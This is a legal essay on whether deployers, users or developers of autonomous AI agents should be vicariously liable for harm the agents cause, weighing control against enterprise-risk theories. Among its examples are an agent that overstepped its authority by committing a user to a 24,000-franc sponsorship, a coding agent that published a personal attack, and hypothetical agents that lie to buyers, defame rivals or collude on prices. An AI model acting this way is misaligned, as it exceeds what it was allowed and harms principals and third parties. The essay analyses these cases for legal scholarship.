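# Vicarious Liability for Autonomous AI Agents: Control or Enterprise Risk?

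## What is vicarious liability, and why does it matter for AI agents?

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong that another person committed. It depends on the relationship between the two, so the person held liable need not have been at fault. It is part of tort law, the branch of private law under which people who suffer certain kinds of harm can claim money from whoever is responsible. The most common case is an employer's liability for an employee's carelessness. In common-law countries such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, where judges developed much of private law case by case, lawyers also call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

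An English chief justice mentioned the rule as early as 1698. The wrongdoer in such cases has normally been a human being, but AI agents now do some of the work that employees do. These are software systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. When an agent harms an outsider, it is not obvious whether the business or individual it was working for should pay even without being careless. The answer depends partly on why employers are liable for harm their employees cause, and lawyers have two main explanations.

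### A delivery driver and a pedestrian

Suppose a driver employed by a bakery glances at her phone on her morning round, goes through a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian can sue the driver, who was careless. He can also sue the bakery, and will often prefer to, because it is more likely to have insurance or money. He does not have to show that the bakery did anything wrong. The bakery is liable even if it checked her licence, trained her, serviced the van and banned phones at the wheel.

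*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) lists three elements a plaintiff must establish to hold an employer vicariously liable: a tort, committed by an employee, in the course of employment.

A tort is a civil wrong. The tort here is negligence, because the driver caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. *Vicarious Liability*, an Open Casebook teaching text, explains that the claimant must prove every element of negligence against the employee. If the claimant ran out in front of a careful driver, neither she nor the bakery owes him anything. Liability is therefore strict for the employer, who pays without being at fault, but it still depends on the employee having committed a wrong. The employee also remains liable. According to Huberman, an employer who has paid typically has a right to recover the money from the employee.

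The driver must also be an employee, a requirement discussed separately below because it raises its own difficulties. She must have been acting in the course of employment, which American lawyers call the scope of employment. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, places an employee within that scope when she is performing assigned work or "engaging in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control". An independent course of conduct that she does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer falls outside it. The bakery's ban on phones does not by itself prevent liability, because doing authorised work in a forbidden way can still count as doing the work. If she had abandoned her round and driven to the beach, a court might call the trip a "frolic" of her own and find the bakery not liable.

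### Employees, contractors and the employer's own fault

Employers are generally not liable for harm caused by independent contractors, who run their own businesses. Open Casebook compares a shop clerk with an electrician who comes in to fix the lights. The clerk works the hours the owner sets and follows the owner's instructions, while the electrician sets his own hours and fees, brings his own tools and decides how to do the job. The owner is liable if the clerk carelessly injures a customer, but usually not if the electrician does. Employers can still be liable for contractors in some cases, such as when the work is especially dangerous or involves a duty that the law does not let anyone delegate.

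Most workers are harder to classify than the clerk or the electrician. The American Law Institute counts a worker as an employee if the principal directs how the work is done or has the right to. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The institute's older Restatement, from 1958, lists ten factors for courts to weigh, including the skill required, who supplies the tools, how long the engagement lasts and whether pay is by the hour or by the job.

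The facts of *Hollis v Vabu Pty Ltd* (2001), decided by the High Court of Australia, are close to the bakery's, with a bicycle instead of a van. In December 1994 a cyclist on a Sydney footpath knocked down a man named Hollis and left. Nobody ever identified the rider, but his jacket carried the name Crisis Couriers, the trading name of a company called Vabu. Hollis needed surgery and was left with a permanent 25 per cent deficit in his knee. The trial judge found the rider negligent but ruled for Vabu because he considered its couriers independent contractors. He felt bound by a 1996 tax case in which an appeal court had classed them that way, partly because they paid for their own vehicles.

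The High Court disagreed and ordered Vabu to pay A$176,313. Vabu set the pay rates without negotiation, allocated jobs by radio, required its uniform and took charge of discipline. The riders supplied their own bicycles, but the judges thought a bicycle was hardly a "very considerable" expense. Courts looking at much the same working arrangements therefore disagreed about whether the couriers were employees. The case also shows that a victim can recover from the principal without finding the person who did the harm, if he can prove that this person committed a tort while working as the principal's employee.

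An employer can also be directly liable for its own fault. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, name the two usual forms of direct liability: negligent hiring, where a principal picks an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, where it fails to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling one. A bakery that hired a driver with a string of drink-driving convictions might be directly liable for an accident she then caused. The claimant would have to prove what the bakery knew and what a reasonable bakery would have done, neither of which he needs to prove in a vicarious claim. The trial judge in Hollis's case found that Vabu had known for some time that a significant number of its couriers broke traffic rules and endangered pedestrians. Such facts could help prove a direct claim, but Hollis won on vicarious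 liability, which did not require them.

Direct and vicarious liability could both in principle apply to AI. A business that gives an untested AI agent unlimited access to its payment system may be directly liable for the resulting harm under existing negligence law. Vicarious liability becomes important when the business tested the agent, capped its spending and checked its work, but harm happened anyway.

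### AI agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as browsers, email, code or payments. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts such systems with language models that only produce content on request. Its example is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 and which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve tables and book flights. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how, by 2026, people were using agents to restructure large codebases and to send messages for them across several platforms.

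Unlike earlier software, an AI agent can take the last step itself. Yao points out that a user who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the text and decides whether to send it. By contrast, an agent told to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and complete the purchase with no further human input. At each stage it selects a tool, evaluates the result and may revise its plan. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, adds that agents working for two competing companies might collude on price without either company knowing. Customers who never chose to use an agent would then overpay.

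The word "agent" means different things in law and computer science. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Computer scientists use the word for software that plans and acts, and software does not agree to anything in the legal sense. Calling software an agent therefore does not determine whether anyone is liable for what it does.

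Three parties may be involved when an AI agent acts. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the AI model or the agent product. The deployer is the business or individual that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions for a particular task. Suppose a travel company licenses an agent from an AI company and offers it on its website, and a customer tells it to book a week in Lisbon. The AI company is the developer, the travel company is the deployer, and the customer is the user.

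The roles often overlap. Someone who subscribes to an agent to run their own inbox is both deployer and user, and when a firm's staff instruct the firm's agent, the users are the deployer's employees. Several companies may also share the developer's role. Gabison and Xian separate model providers from the providers of agents built on those models, and the Law Commission counts further contributors, such as those who prepare training data or adapt a general model to a specific task. Each of them may have influenced the agent's behaviour and can blame the others for it.

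### Harm without anyone's fault

The Law Commission imagines a household robot whose makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. They followed every applicable standard and tested it thoroughly, seeing no such injury in an enormous number of tests. A family buys one, and it injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish.

The family's negligence claim is difficult because it requires a breach of duty. If everyone involved took all reasonable precautions, nobody breached a duty of care, so nobody is liable in negligence and the family bears the loss. The Law Commission thinks foreseeability is probably not the obstacle. Courts do not require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen, and it is foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might somehow hurt a child.

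The same thing can happen with software that has no body. Suppose a landlord puts an AI agent in charge of a building's heating. The developer tested the agent well, and the landlord chose it with care, limited what it could change and reviewed its logs. During a hard frost, the agent turns the heating off to save energy, the pipes burst and water ruins the stock of the shop next door. The shopkeeper may be unable to show that anyone was careless. If a human caretaker had carelessly done the same, the landlord would have had to pay for the damage.

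Huberman regards this contrast as the central problem, because people who might be liable for doing a task badly themselves can avoid liability by deploying a machine to do it. He attributes the difficulty to the fact that makers do not program all of a machine's behaviour in advance. As a result, neither makers nor users can fully foresee or control that behaviour, and a harmful act may not be traceable to any careless human decision. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly observes that humans cannot perfectly monitor or control their AI agents.

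The shopkeeper cannot recover the loss from the agent itself either. AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission notes, so nobody can sue them, and they own nothing to pay with. The caretaker, by contrast, remains personally liable even where the employer is not. When software causes the loss, a person or company has to bear it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that the AI's share of the fault may be absorbed by deployers and users through greater liability, or by the victim through lower compensation.

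Lawyers disagree about how large this gap is. The Law Commission says only that gaps may arise, and adds that plenty of harm already goes uncompensated without AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing law can largely deal with AI harms. A speaker quoted in the Law Gazette called the gap more theoretical than real, since in most real cases someone decided to use AI and that decision caused the harm. This is a fair point about careless deployment, but it helps the shopkeeper less, because the neighbour deployed the agent carefully. Accidents that happen despite careful deployment will probably make up a growing share of the total as testing and supervision improve, because better care prevents the careless accidents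 first.

Vicarious liability could fill the gap because it does not depend on the principal's fault. But it requires someone other than the principal to commit a tort, and whether software can do so is disputed.

### Two theories and two tests

In *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird*, Gomes and Mohseni (2025) criticise an Australian decision that made employment a threshold requirement for vicarious liability. They want courts to look past the employment label to the doctrine's "fundamental concerns", which they say include control and enterprise risk. Each of these two concerns has developed into a theory of why principals are liable.

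Under the control theory, principals are liable for harm their agents cause because principals can direct how their agents work. This control also lets them prevent harm, and liability gives them a reason to do so.

Under the enterprise-risk theory, principals are liable for harms characteristic of the activity they run and benefit from, meaning harms that the activity makes distinctly more likely than ordinary life does. The theory holds that these harms are a cost of the activity, so whoever benefits from it should pay for them, even if closer direction would not have prevented them.

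The bakery is liable under either theory, because it directs its driver's work and traffic accidents are a characteristic risk of delivering bread by van. With AI agents, the two theories can lead to different results, and two practical tests help to compare them.

One test of each theory is how much oversight it induces, meaning how much a principal spends on limiting, checking, logging and stopping an AI agent. The landlord could have paid someone to approve every change to the heating, which might have saved the shopkeeper's stock but would have removed much of the point of having an agent. A sensible amount of oversight lies somewhere between that and no checking at all, and a liability rule may push principals towards it or away from it. Much depends on whether tying liability to control leads principals to use their control or to avoid having any.

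The other test of each theory is what it implies when an agent does something its principal neither asked for nor allowed. Yao discusses such a case from February 2026, in which a software maintainer said that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected.

The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes, respond to other programmers and write blog posts, and did not review the post before it was published. Blogging was part of the agent's job, but nobody had asked it to attack anyone. If an employee had written the post, a court would ask whether she was still doing her employer's work, however badly, or acting for her own purposes.

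## Can software that is not a legal person commit a tort for someone else?

The bakery's driver committed a tort because she owed the pedestrian a duty of care and broke it. An AI agent owes nobody a duty, since only legal persons have duties, and it lacks the intentions, in the ordinary sense, that some torts require. Critics therefore object that the agent commits no tort for which its principal could be liable. Huberman accepts that, on a conventional reading of tort law, harm from a machine's unforeseen behaviour resembles damage from a natural event. On that reading, the shopkeeper whose stock the heating agent ruined would be in the same position as if lightning had burst the pipes.

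American agency law supports the objection. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement, principal and agent must both be persons, meaning individuals, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. The official commentary (§1.04, comment e), as quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or ..." and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares them to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. She thinks a program's malfunction, even one nobody anticipated, has the same consequences for its user as the failure of any other tool. The shopkeeper would then have to prove that the landlord used the tool carelessly, or that the tool was defective.

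In the 2006 comment, the Institute wrote only that programs are instrumentalities "at present". Powell, who wants the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons, argues that the Institute had only simple automated programs in mind. Courts can also depart from a Restatement, because it is not legislation. But the Restatement's definition of a person depends on whether an entity can hold rights and obligations, and software does not gain that legal capacity by becoming more sophisticated.

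Legislatures could remove the objection by making AI agents legal persons, as companies are. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, thinks this unwise because an algorithm has no body to jail and no money to pay with, and legal rights tend to follow legal responsibilities. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan adds that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, consider personhood unnecessary because courts can attribute conduct to a person or company without giving the software that produced it legal status. Earlier work offers three ways to do this.

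### Judging what the agent did

In negligence cases, courts compare what a driver did with what a reasonable driver would have done, regardless of the driver's intentions. Huberman thinks courts can judge a machine the same way, without inspecting its algorithm. In his view, a self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has behaved negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision.

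He borrows an illustration from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. In the first case, a crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, which is negligence. In the second, a crane with a competent operator tips over because it is defective, so product liability applies. In the third, a computer operates the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place. Existing law treats the third case like the second, but Abbott would treat it like the first, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same mistake.

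Huberman justifies treating software as an actor by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims. For example, someone playing chess against a computer does best to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, because working through its code would take far too long. Huberman wants courts to adopt this stance only when deciding liability. He admits that it is a legal fiction and takes no position on whether machines really have beliefs or aims.

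The fiction allows a court to find that a tort occurred, but the court must still connect that tort to the deployer. To make the connection, Huberman classifies the machine as a "pure legal agent", a category he takes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White. Such an agent can change its deployer's legal position without having one of its own.

The weakness in treating software as a tortfeasor is that calling its behaviour negligent does not explain who owed the victim a duty of care. Huberman replies that the machine acts only for its deployer's purposes, so a court can judge its conduct as a stand-in for the deployer's. This argument works best if the deployer owed the duty all along. The landlord owed the shopkeeper a duty to run the heating carefully, and the agent's conduct shows whether he did. But then the court hardly needs to find that the agent itself committed a "tort", and it would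 be simpler to say that the landlord acted through the software.

Huberman also wrote about physical machines, such as cars and surgical robots, which injure people or damage property. An agent that sends emails and makes payments is more likely to cause financial loss or harm someone's reputation, and the torts that cover such harm more often require a particular state of mind.

### Software as part of the company

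Diamantis says the principal acts through the software, at least when the principal is a company. A company has no hands or brain, so courts had to decide what would count as its acts, and they chose the acts of its employees. He would also count the acts of its algorithms. He thinks a company can act through an algorithm as a person acts with her hand, which is not a separate agent, so no second wrongdoer is necessary. He would treat an algorithm as part of the company if the company both controls it and claims substantial benefits from it.

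One of Diamantis's examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. A human monitor sat in the car, but the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and they could not charge the software. Diamantis argues that Uber itself was driving, because it had designed the system, monitored it and could override it.

This avoids the fiction of a software wrongdoer, but it supplies only part of a negligence claim, because Diamantis says the claimant must generally show fault as well as an act. Suppose a property company owns the building with the burst pipes. On Diamantis's account, the company itself turned off the heating in a hard frost. If the court judges fault by what the managers knew and did, the shopkeeper loses again, because the managers were careful. If it judges the act itself, he wins, because no reasonable landlord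 turns off the heating in a frost. Diamantis has argued elsewhere for inferring a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether by people or algorithms. That points towards judging the act itself, although one burst pipe is weak evidence of a pattern.

The account also fits individuals badly. Courts can enlarge a company's body because they had to invent it, whereas a human being already has one. Diamantis assumed that a corporation stands behind every significant algorithm, which was reasonable in 2021, but private individuals now run agents that write code and publish blog posts.

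### Standards that need no intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that AI systems lack intentions of the kind humans have, but argue that liability need not depend on them. Courts already decide cases without direct access to a defendant's thoughts. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, treating someone who acts knowing that a result is practically certain as having intended it. In negligence cases, they compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should generally not lower a person's duty of care.

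Some think the best reason for making liability depend on a particular state of mind is to protect human freedom. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a stricter rule would deter people from public debate. Software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so this reason does not apply to it.

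It is less clear whose conduct they would measure. Their principle about replacing human agents suggests comparing the heating agent with a human caretaker. The shopkeeper would then recover his money, because a landlord who employed a careless caretaker would have had to pay. But they also write that holding AI agents to objective standards means holding the people who use them to standards of reasonable care. When they discuss defamation, they reject the comparison between a language model and a careless journalist, treat the model as a possibly defective product, and ask whether its designers were negligent. If the court looks only at people's precautions, a landlord who took every reasonable one owes the shopkeeper nothing.

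### How would a court decide that the agent behaved wrongly?

The obvious standard is that of the reasonable person. A Lawfare article describes the usual test as what a reasonably prudent person would have done, which a jury ordinarily decides. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the standard offers useful guidance for AI systems, which work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm. The shopkeeper would produce the agent's logs, showing its temperature readings and the command it sent. The court would then ask what a competent caretaker with the same information would have done, and the answer is that he would have left the heating on. Huberman sees this simplicity as a main attraction, because proving a defect in an algorithm requires expensive technical evidence.

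Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks the human standard is too low, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. An AI system often can't be compared only with other AI systems, because there are too few of them. He would call an algorithm negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all people and AI systems engaged in the same activity.

Suppose a bakery uses automated vans whose driving system injures 1.2 people per million miles. Human drivers injure 2 people per million miles, and automated vans as a group injure 0.5. These figures are invented, and they stay fixed while the shares of driving done by humans and by automated vans change.

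| Period | Human-driven vans | Automated vans | Combined rate per million miles | The bakery's system (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 900 million miles, 1,800 injuries | 100 million miles, 50 injuries | 1,850 ÷ 1,000 = 1.85 | Not negligent |
| Later | 200 million miles, 400 injuries | 800 million miles, 400 injuries | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80 | Negligent |

The bakery's system would pass in both periods if the court compared it only with humans, and fail in both if the court compared it only with AI. Under the combined rate, it passes at first and fails later because safer automated vans by then do most of the driving, even though the system itself is no more dangerous than before.

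Unlike the reasonable-person test, which applies to a single act, Diamantis's test applies to a system's record. Suppose that in the early period the bakery's system runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian would recover under the reasonable-person test, because a reasonable driver would have stopped. He would recover nothing under the combined rate, because the system is safer than average. A human driver with a clean thirty-year record would still be liable for running that light.

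The reasonable-person test is the better fit if the purpose is to treat the victim as well as if a human had done the job. Diamantis instead wants firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. An algorithm's accident record is more informative for that purpose, but someone has to count the accidents. This is feasible for injuries per mile, though much harder for heating decisions or outgoing emails.

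### Fraud and other torts that require intent

Negligence is the easiest case for all these accounts, because a court can find it without examining anyone's mind. Fraud is harder because, broadly, the speaker must know that a statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and must intend the victim to rely on it. Suppose a car dealer tells an AI agent to maximise sales. The agent opens a file showing that a car has been in a crash, then tells a buyer that the car has never crashed. A human salesman who did this would have committed fraud, and the dealer could be vicariously liable for it.

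Ayres and Balkin would have the court presume that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, which would include the buyer's reliance. But where a tort requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, they would also ask whether the people who design, maintain and use the system behaved reasonably. This makes the buyer's claim easier to prove but brings it closer to negligence. The change can affect how much a claimant receives. In American copyright law, for example, wilful infringement can bring damages of up to $150,000 per work, and Ayres and Balkin conclude that a language model cannot infringe wilfully.

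Gervais and Nay would still ask whether an AI agent acted intentionally, and would judge this by its behaviour. They propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and draw on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. In the dealer's case, a court might consider whether the agent had read the crash record, whether it repeated the assurance when the buyer asked again and whether the falsehood served its sales target. An agent that made up a clean history without having seen any record would look careless rather than dishonest.

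Huberman's reasonable-care test does not settle such cases, and Diamantis leaves the company's state of mind to a separate theory. For now, a buyer would probably be wise to frame the claim as negligence if possible.

### Are consent and loyalty necessary?

The American Law Institute's definition of agency requires the agent's consent and a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent must put the principal's interests first. Software can neither consent nor owe such a duty, so it seems not to meet the definition even if its behaviour can count as negligent.

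Huberman considers both requirements redundant for machines. Human agents must choose to serve, and the law demands their loyalty, because they have interests of their own, which machines lack. In his view, agency depends on one party giving another the power to decide on its behalf. But an agent without interests of its own can still pursue something its principal did not want. Kolt (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that machines will be loyal by default, listing loyalty among the problems that AI agents raise and warning that monitoring and incentives may not work on systems whose decisions people cannot interpret.

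The shopkeeper does not need to settle that dispute. Consent protects the agent, who might not want to serve, and loyalty protects the principal. Vicarious liability protects outsiders, and even a disloyal employee can make her employer liable. The absence of consent and loyalty is a good reason not to apply all of agency law to software, but it does not explain why a stranger should bear the loss.

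### Is this strict liability under another name?

If the software cannot be a wrongdoer and the principal was careful, making the principal pay is strict liability as far as the principal is concerned, just as it is when the bakery answers for its human driver. But under Huberman's rule, the victim must still prove that the software failed to act as a reasonable person would have in its place. Suppose the gas company warns of a leak during the frost, the agent shuts down the boiler and the pipes burst. If the landlord were strictly liable for all harm the agent causes, he would pay. Under Huberman's rule he would not, because a reasonable caretaker would have done the same. Huberman insists on this limit because he regards liability for every harm a machine causes as foreign to tort law.

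How much the limit matters depends on the work. A vehicle in traffic will sometimes hit someone even when it drives well. An agent that controls heating seldom causes a burst pipe when it operates sensibly, so the two rules would usually give the same result for it. When software does the work, the victim also has no employee to sue, and the employer has no employee to recover from. This is a small loss in practice, because employees can rarely afford to pay.

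Strict liability would also leave open the question of who is liable. Diamantis points out that different companies may develop, own, license, modify and use the same algorithm. He would hold liable the company that controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Huberman gives arguments for holding either users or distributors liable but does not choose between them.

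## What does the control theory say, and whom does it hold liable?

Diamantis would hold a company liable for harm done by an algorithm that the company controls and benefits from. The control requirement comes from the law of employers and employees, where judges have used the idea of control for more than one purpose.

### From commands to supervision

*The Basis of Vicarious Liability* (Laski, 1916) begins with the undisputed rule that a master is liable for the consequences when he orders his servant to do something or approves the act afterwards. A farmer who tells his servant to pull down a neighbour's fence, for example, is liable as if he had pulled it down himself. Laski thought that English law went little further than this until the late seventeenth century, and he attributed the change to Chief Justice Holt.

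In *Turberville v Stampe* (1697), one of Holt's cases, a fire meant to burn stubble in one man's field spread to his neighbour's heath. According to the report, a master is responsible for what his servant does in the course of his employment, "though without particular directions". Holt said that if the servant lit the fire as part of ordinary farm work, the court would presume he had his master's authority, because the fire was for the master's benefit. Holt thus kept the old requirement that the master authorise the act, but made it much easier to satisfy.

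Later judges also spoke of an implied command, which Laski dismissed as a fiction. The idea fails when the servant does something the master has forbidden. His example is Admiral Parker, whose subordinate Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing Parker's order. It would be odd to say Parker commanded what Nelson did next. Similarly, the bakery that bans phones at the wheel can't have impliedly commanded its driver to look at one.

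In 1839 Lord Brougham argued instead that an employer is liable because he "set the whole thing in motion" and the servant acts for his benefit and under his direction. Laski objected that an employer also sets an independent contractor's work in motion but is not ordinarily liable for it.

Laski had more respect for a passage by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that liability gives a master an interest in knowing his servants' characters and watching over their conduct. It makes him "an inspector of police, a domestic magistrate". Bentham's argument is close to the modern control theory, and it does not depend on pretending that the master ordered the harm.

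Employers' control became the usual explanation for vicarious liability, and also a test for it. Diamantis writes that courts explained the doctrine this way from the beginning, but that slightly oversimplifies the history, since Holt's reason in *Turberville* was presumed authority and benefit.

### Control as a reason and control as a test

Bentham's argument explains why employers should pay for harm their workers cause. Courts have also used control to decide which workers count as employees. They look at whether the person paying may tell the worker how to do the job, as well as what job to do. A shop owner may tell a clerk how to serve customers but normally lets an electrician decide how to do the wiring.

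The two uses fit together well when the employer knows the work, because someone who may direct each step can usually prevent accidents too. They fit less well when the worker has a skill the employer lacks. In 1955 the High Court of Australia had to decide whether a circus acrobat was an employee, although no manager could usefully give him instructions in mid-air. The judges looked for "lawful authority to command so far as there is scope for it". They added that there must always be some room for command, even if only in incidental matters.

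The UK Supreme Court quoted that passage with approval in *Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (2024), a tax case about whether part-time football referees were employees. The Court also described how the test had loosened. Control was once generally decisive, provided that the worker had agreed to work personally for pay. Since a 1968 judgment, it has been necessary but not sufficient. The judge in that case broke control down into the power to decide what the worker does, how, by what means, when and where. The Supreme Court said that courts need not require an unduly high degree of control, partly because far fewer people now work fixed hours in tightly prescribed roles.

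An employer may also have control without using it. In *White & Anor v Troutbeck SA* (2013), two caretakers ran their own working days with little interference from the company that engaged them. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the test was whether the company had kept a sufficient right to control what they did, even if it had given up day-to-day control. The courts eventually treated the caretakers as employees.

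These British cases concern tax and employment rights, and English law no longer confines vicarious liability to employers, but the distinction they draw is still useful for AI agents. Exercised control is the direction and supervision a principal actually carries out, while the right to control is the power to direct the work, whether or not the principal uses it. The American Law Institute accepts either as a sign of employment. With AI agents, much depends on which one a court considers.

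### Who controls an algorithm?

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, applies Bentham's kind of argument to AI. An AI system cannot pay damages, and its victims can do little to protect themselves. The human or company in control can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Lior therefore treats whoever is in control as the principal and would hold them strictly liable. She accepts that the exact definition of the principal may vary.

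Diamantis explains control by comparing algorithms to employees. An employer can influence employees through orders, pay, monitoring, training and discipline. These cost money, so a company will probably do too little of them unless it has to pay for the harm its employees cause. He thinks the same is true of algorithms. A company can choose training data more carefully, test the system before release, audit it afterwards, add checks that run while it operates, and update it when problems appear. It can also withdraw the system, as Microsoft did with Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016.

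Courts can use a crude measure of control for employees, because an employer who sets someone's pay and can dismiss her can normally train and discipline her as well. Control over an algorithm is harder to measure, because several companies may each have some influence over it. Diamantis would therefore have courts look directly at four powers: to design the algorithm, to shut it down, to modify it and to override its decisions. No single power is decisive, but the more of them a company has, the more control it has.

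Diamantis also counts indirect power as control, meaning legal or economic influence over another company that could act. In the case of the heating agent whose decision burst the pipes, the developer designed the agent and can modify it through updates. The landlord can switch it off or overrule a setting, but if he owns only one building, he probably has no say in the design. A company with thousands of buildings might be able to insist on a frost warning as a condition of renewing its contract, and Diamantis would count that as control too.

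More than one company may therefore control the same algorithm, so the victim may have several possible defendants. In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), a case about abuse at a residential school, the UK Supreme Court already treated it as settled in English law that two defendants can each be vicariously liable for a single tort.

But Diamantis does not think control is enough. His counterexample is a social media company that has all four powers over its platform, since it designed the platform, modifies it regularly, and can take it down or override anything it does. Some users still exploit the platform's features to send offensive messages, infringe copyright or steal identities. Diamantis thinks it would be unfair to hold the company automatically liable if it has used its control responsibly, because some or all of the fault lies with the user.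 The company's shareholders and employees would bear the cost, and companies might become reluctant to innovate. In his view, the law's interest in prevention goes no further than encouraging responsible oversight.

The example is persuasive, but that last reason would also excuse the bakery, which used its control responsibly and still has to pay the pedestrian. If the law required only responsible oversight from people in control, ordinary negligence would make vicarious liability unnecessary.

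Diamantis argues for going beyond negligence because companies know best how much control is worth its cost, so a company that pays for all the harm will work out the right amount. But this argument applies to the platform as much as to the bakery. The two cases differ because the driver was doing the bakery's work, while the abusive user was pursuing his own ends. Control does not capture that difference, which is presumably why Diamantis also requires that the company benefit, a combination he develops further in *Employed Algorithms* (2022).

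### The user who sets only the goal

Diamantis worries that the control theory makes too many people liable, while Yao uses it to exempt one important group from liability. Yao starts from the rule that a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for wrongful methods that the contractor chooses.

A person who tells an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot at a conference specifies only the result. The agent chooses whom to contact, what to offer and which terms to accept. Yao concludes that the relationship resembles hiring a contractor. If the agent's methods cause harm, liability should fall on the developer or deployer who gave it such wide capabilities without adequate limits, and not automatically on the user.

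Yao's example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure commitment. If the system let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, the developer or deployer may be liable.

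Heyneman was mainly trying to avoid a bill of his own, so his case does not quite test vicarious liability. Suppose instead that the agent had improved his chances by telling the organisers that a rival speaker had faked her credentials, and the rival lost an engagement as a result. On Yao's analysis, the rival should generally seek compensation from the developer or deployer, because Heyneman asked only for a speaking slot and had no part in choosing the lie.

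The think tank interface reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI agents with self-driving cars. It says that under UK law, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the car, is responsible for offences that result from how the vehicle drives itself. It argues that responsibility for AI agents should likewise move to developers as users lose control. The comparison is fair for users who have as little control as a passenger, but many users of AI agents have more.

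The comparison to contractors also has problems. A contractor is a business with money or insurance, so if a court releases the client, the victim can usually still sue the contractor. An AI agent has neither money nor insurance. Yao would let the victim sue the developer instead, but mainly for supplying a badly designed system. If the design was reasonable, the victim may have nobody to sue.

A contractor can also refuse instructions, as well as choose methods. An electrician, for example, can refuse to wire a socket the way a customer wants. But a user can normally interrupt an AI agent halfway through a task, rewrite its instructions or cut off its access to an account. In this respect the agent is more like the caretakers, who managed their own days but worked for someone entitled to direct them. Yao concentrates on the control that users exercise, but a court that looked at users' right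 to control the agent might well reach the opposite result.

It is also not always clear whether a person is a user or a deployer in Yao's sense. The landlord set the heating agent's goal, as a user does, but he also chose its permissions and put it to work in his building, as a deployer does. Yao would release him as a user but might hold him liable as a deployer. Gervais and Nay avoid this problem by attributing an AI system's conduct to the identifiable people behind it. They rely on much the same law of agency that leads Yao to release the user.

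### The autonomy paradox

If control is the reason for liability, giving an agent more autonomy seems to weaken the case for holding its principal liable. Suppose three landlords use the same heating agent. Alice approves every change it makes. Ben sets a temperature range and checks the logs once a week. Carl tells the agent to cut the fuel bill and never checks on it again. If liability depended on how much control each landlord exercised, Alice would be the most exposed and Carl the least, although Carl's agent is the most likely to cause a burst pipe. Landlords would then have a reason to supervise their agents less.

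Negligence law offers a partial answer, because Carl may have been careless. Yao similarly argues that users who knowingly switch an agent to autonomous mode are choosing to relax control, which may increase their share of the fault. But the shopkeeper would have to prove that a reasonable landlord would have monitored the agent. This will probably become harder as agents improve, because leaving a reliable agent alone is often sensible. Carl could then avoid both vicarious liability, because he did not control the agent, and direct liability, because he had no good reason to control it.

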